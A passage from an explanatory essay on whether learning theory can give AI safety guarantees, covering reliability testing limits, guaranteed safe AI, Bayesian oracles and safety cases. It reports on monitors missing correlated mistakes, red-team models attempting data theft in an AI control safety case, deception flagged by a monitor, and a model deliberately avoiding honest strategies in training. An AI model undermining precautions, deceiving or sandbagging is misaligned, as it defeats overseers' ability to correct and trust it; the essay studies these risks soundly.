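The paper also gives reasons to expect that a theory would improve safety. Governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and a theory could help them identify the quantities worth regulating. Researchers could also use it to test the assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a theory of training might show when this is true.

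These benefits are mostly still to come. The paper lists predicting scaling-law exponents from first principles as an open problem, and it says the theory is likely to fail for many small or specially constructed systems. It also places learning mechanics at the opposite end of the field from the study of a model's personality and goals.

In a 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety needs guarantees about the worst case because, as AI systems take over important work, a few simultaneous failures could quickly become catastrophic. Developers normally correct failures after finding them in use, which doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. A capable model might also undermine the precautions against it.

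This argument supports generalization bounds less than it may seem to. Even a bound for the worst *distribution* of data limits only an average over inputs, whereas Christiano is concerned with the worst *input*, however rare. So neither average-case theory nor worst-case bounds give the assurance he wants, though the choice between them matters a great deal for explaining deep learning.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

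Aviation engineers face the same problem. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if we know nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. We can therefore infer little about the next million hours from a thousand hours of successful operation. An engineer can be confident of extreme reliability after a practical amount of testing only if they were nearly confident of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered several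 sources of prior confidence, including a good development process, experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged none strong enough for the most demanding targets.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected combining several less reliable programs as a way around the problem. Suppose a language model makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 10,000, and a monitor misses one dangerous mistake in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a mistake gets through once in 100 million cases. But if the monitor tends to miss the same mistakes that the model makes, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000. Confirming the lower rate directly would take about 300 million trials, the kind of test the combination was supposed to avoid. Independence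 isn't a safe assumption either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs for the same task failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

A good prior argument can be very valuable. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure, from a proof, that a system never fails in its intended setting. If the proof has missed something, the system fails at some unknown constant rate. The system then passes 10,000 independent tests. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a very low one does little harm, so the worst case is a rate of about one in 10,000. Even in that case, by Bayes' rule, the chance of failure on the next use is at most about one in 2.7 million. The tests alone would give a 95% upper limit of three in 10,000 on the failure rate. Lowering the chance of failure on the next use to at most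 one in a billion would take about 3.7 million tests with the same proof, or 10,000 tests and a prior doubt of about one in 37,000.

### Can a learning bound supply the prior argument?

A generalization bound is a poor source of this kind of confidence, because it always permits some error and is itself a way of counting successes. In the most favorable case, a model makes no errors at all on n training examples. The compression bound then limits its error rate to

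(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where L is the length of its description in bits. If L is zero, this is the rule of three at δ = 0.05, and a longer description only makes it worse. The mathematics model that Zhu and colleagues trained had an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 training prompts. Even if it had answered every prompt correctly, this formula would only have guaranteed an error rate below 1.2%. The same number of fresh prompts without an error would have guaranteed less than one error in 150,000.

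Holding back half the labeled examples for a test is nearly always better than relying on a compression bound, even though the bound could save data by using the same examples for training and for the guarantee. With the square-root bounds at 95% confidence, and the same measured error in both cases, the compression bound on all the examples is tighter only if the model's description is shorter than about 4.3 bits. The update of Lamb and colleagues' safety judge is 80 bits long, which is remarkably short for a language model but far above that limit. The main drawback of holding back data is that the model may learn less from the remaining half.

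Theory has a clearer advantage before training, when there is no model to test. A sample-complexity theorem can then show that a certain amount of data will be enough, or that no method could succeed with less. But developers of language models use scaling laws to decide how much data to use, because the theorems guarantee success only with far more data than the models need.

### Guaranteed safe AI

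David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a different source of prior confidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish that harm is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability.

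For a system that controls the valves of a chemical plant, the world model would contain the equations for pressure and temperature, with ranges for anything uncertain, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. A large neural network could propose a plan, and a much simpler program could reject any plan without a valid proof, so engineers would not need to prove anything about the network itself. Such a guarantee would cover every situation that the world model allows, including ones too rare to occur in a test. This is much closer to what Christiano wants than a limit on average loss is.

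But the guarantee depends on the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody has sufficiently detailed models or measurements for the most serious threats. Proving that a new molecule is harmless to people, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will soon remove these obstacles. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which helps with the verifier but not with checking that the equations describe the real plant.

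Specifications are just as hard to write for a general assistant. Engineers can specify a maximum pressure as a number, but no one has a formal definition of dangerous advice or a misleading summary. Supporters reply that a safety specification need only exclude serious harms, not capture everything people value. Still, the approach is more promising for industrial control or software with precise requirements than for open-ended conversation.

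Learning theory applies again if the system has to learn its world model from data. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues studied this case in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system considers many possible theories of the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, it looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk of harm, and it blocks the action if that risk is too great. They prove upper bounds on the true risk both with and without i.i.d. data. The proofs require the true theory to be among the candidates, so they don't cover a danger that no candidate describes.

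### Evidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power have long required safety cases, and AI developers and governments have begun to adopt the idea. Most of the statistical evidence in safety cases comes from direct measurement.

Three documents from 2025 report on AI models or set standards for evaluating them, and none relies on a generalization bound. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that a monitor flagged 2.1% of answers from GPT-5 with reasoning as deceptive in real ChatGPT conversations, down from 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report judged the risk from its deployed models' own misaligned actions to be very low but not completely negligible, based on behavioral tests, monitoring and the models' limited abilities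 rather than a calculated probability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) shows why such a bound would often not fit. It considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to steal sensitive data. A red team builds models that attempt the theft, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them. The search for successful attacks replaces the i.i.d. assumption. The measured rate is more relevant to a hostile agent than an average over ordinary traffic would be, but it assumes that the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the agent.

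Learning theory has a larger role in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). In debate, two copies of a model argue over an answer, and training rewards the one that convinces a judge. The sketch requires evidence that the model has become good at debating and that good debating implies mostly honest answers. Training continues during deployment, as in online learning, to keep errors rare even if the inputs change. Buhl and colleagues restrict the argument to uses that can tolerate some errors, and they list research problems that must be solved before it could support a real deployment. One is exploration, because a model that deliberately avoids honest strategies during training may never receive the rewards that would make it honest.
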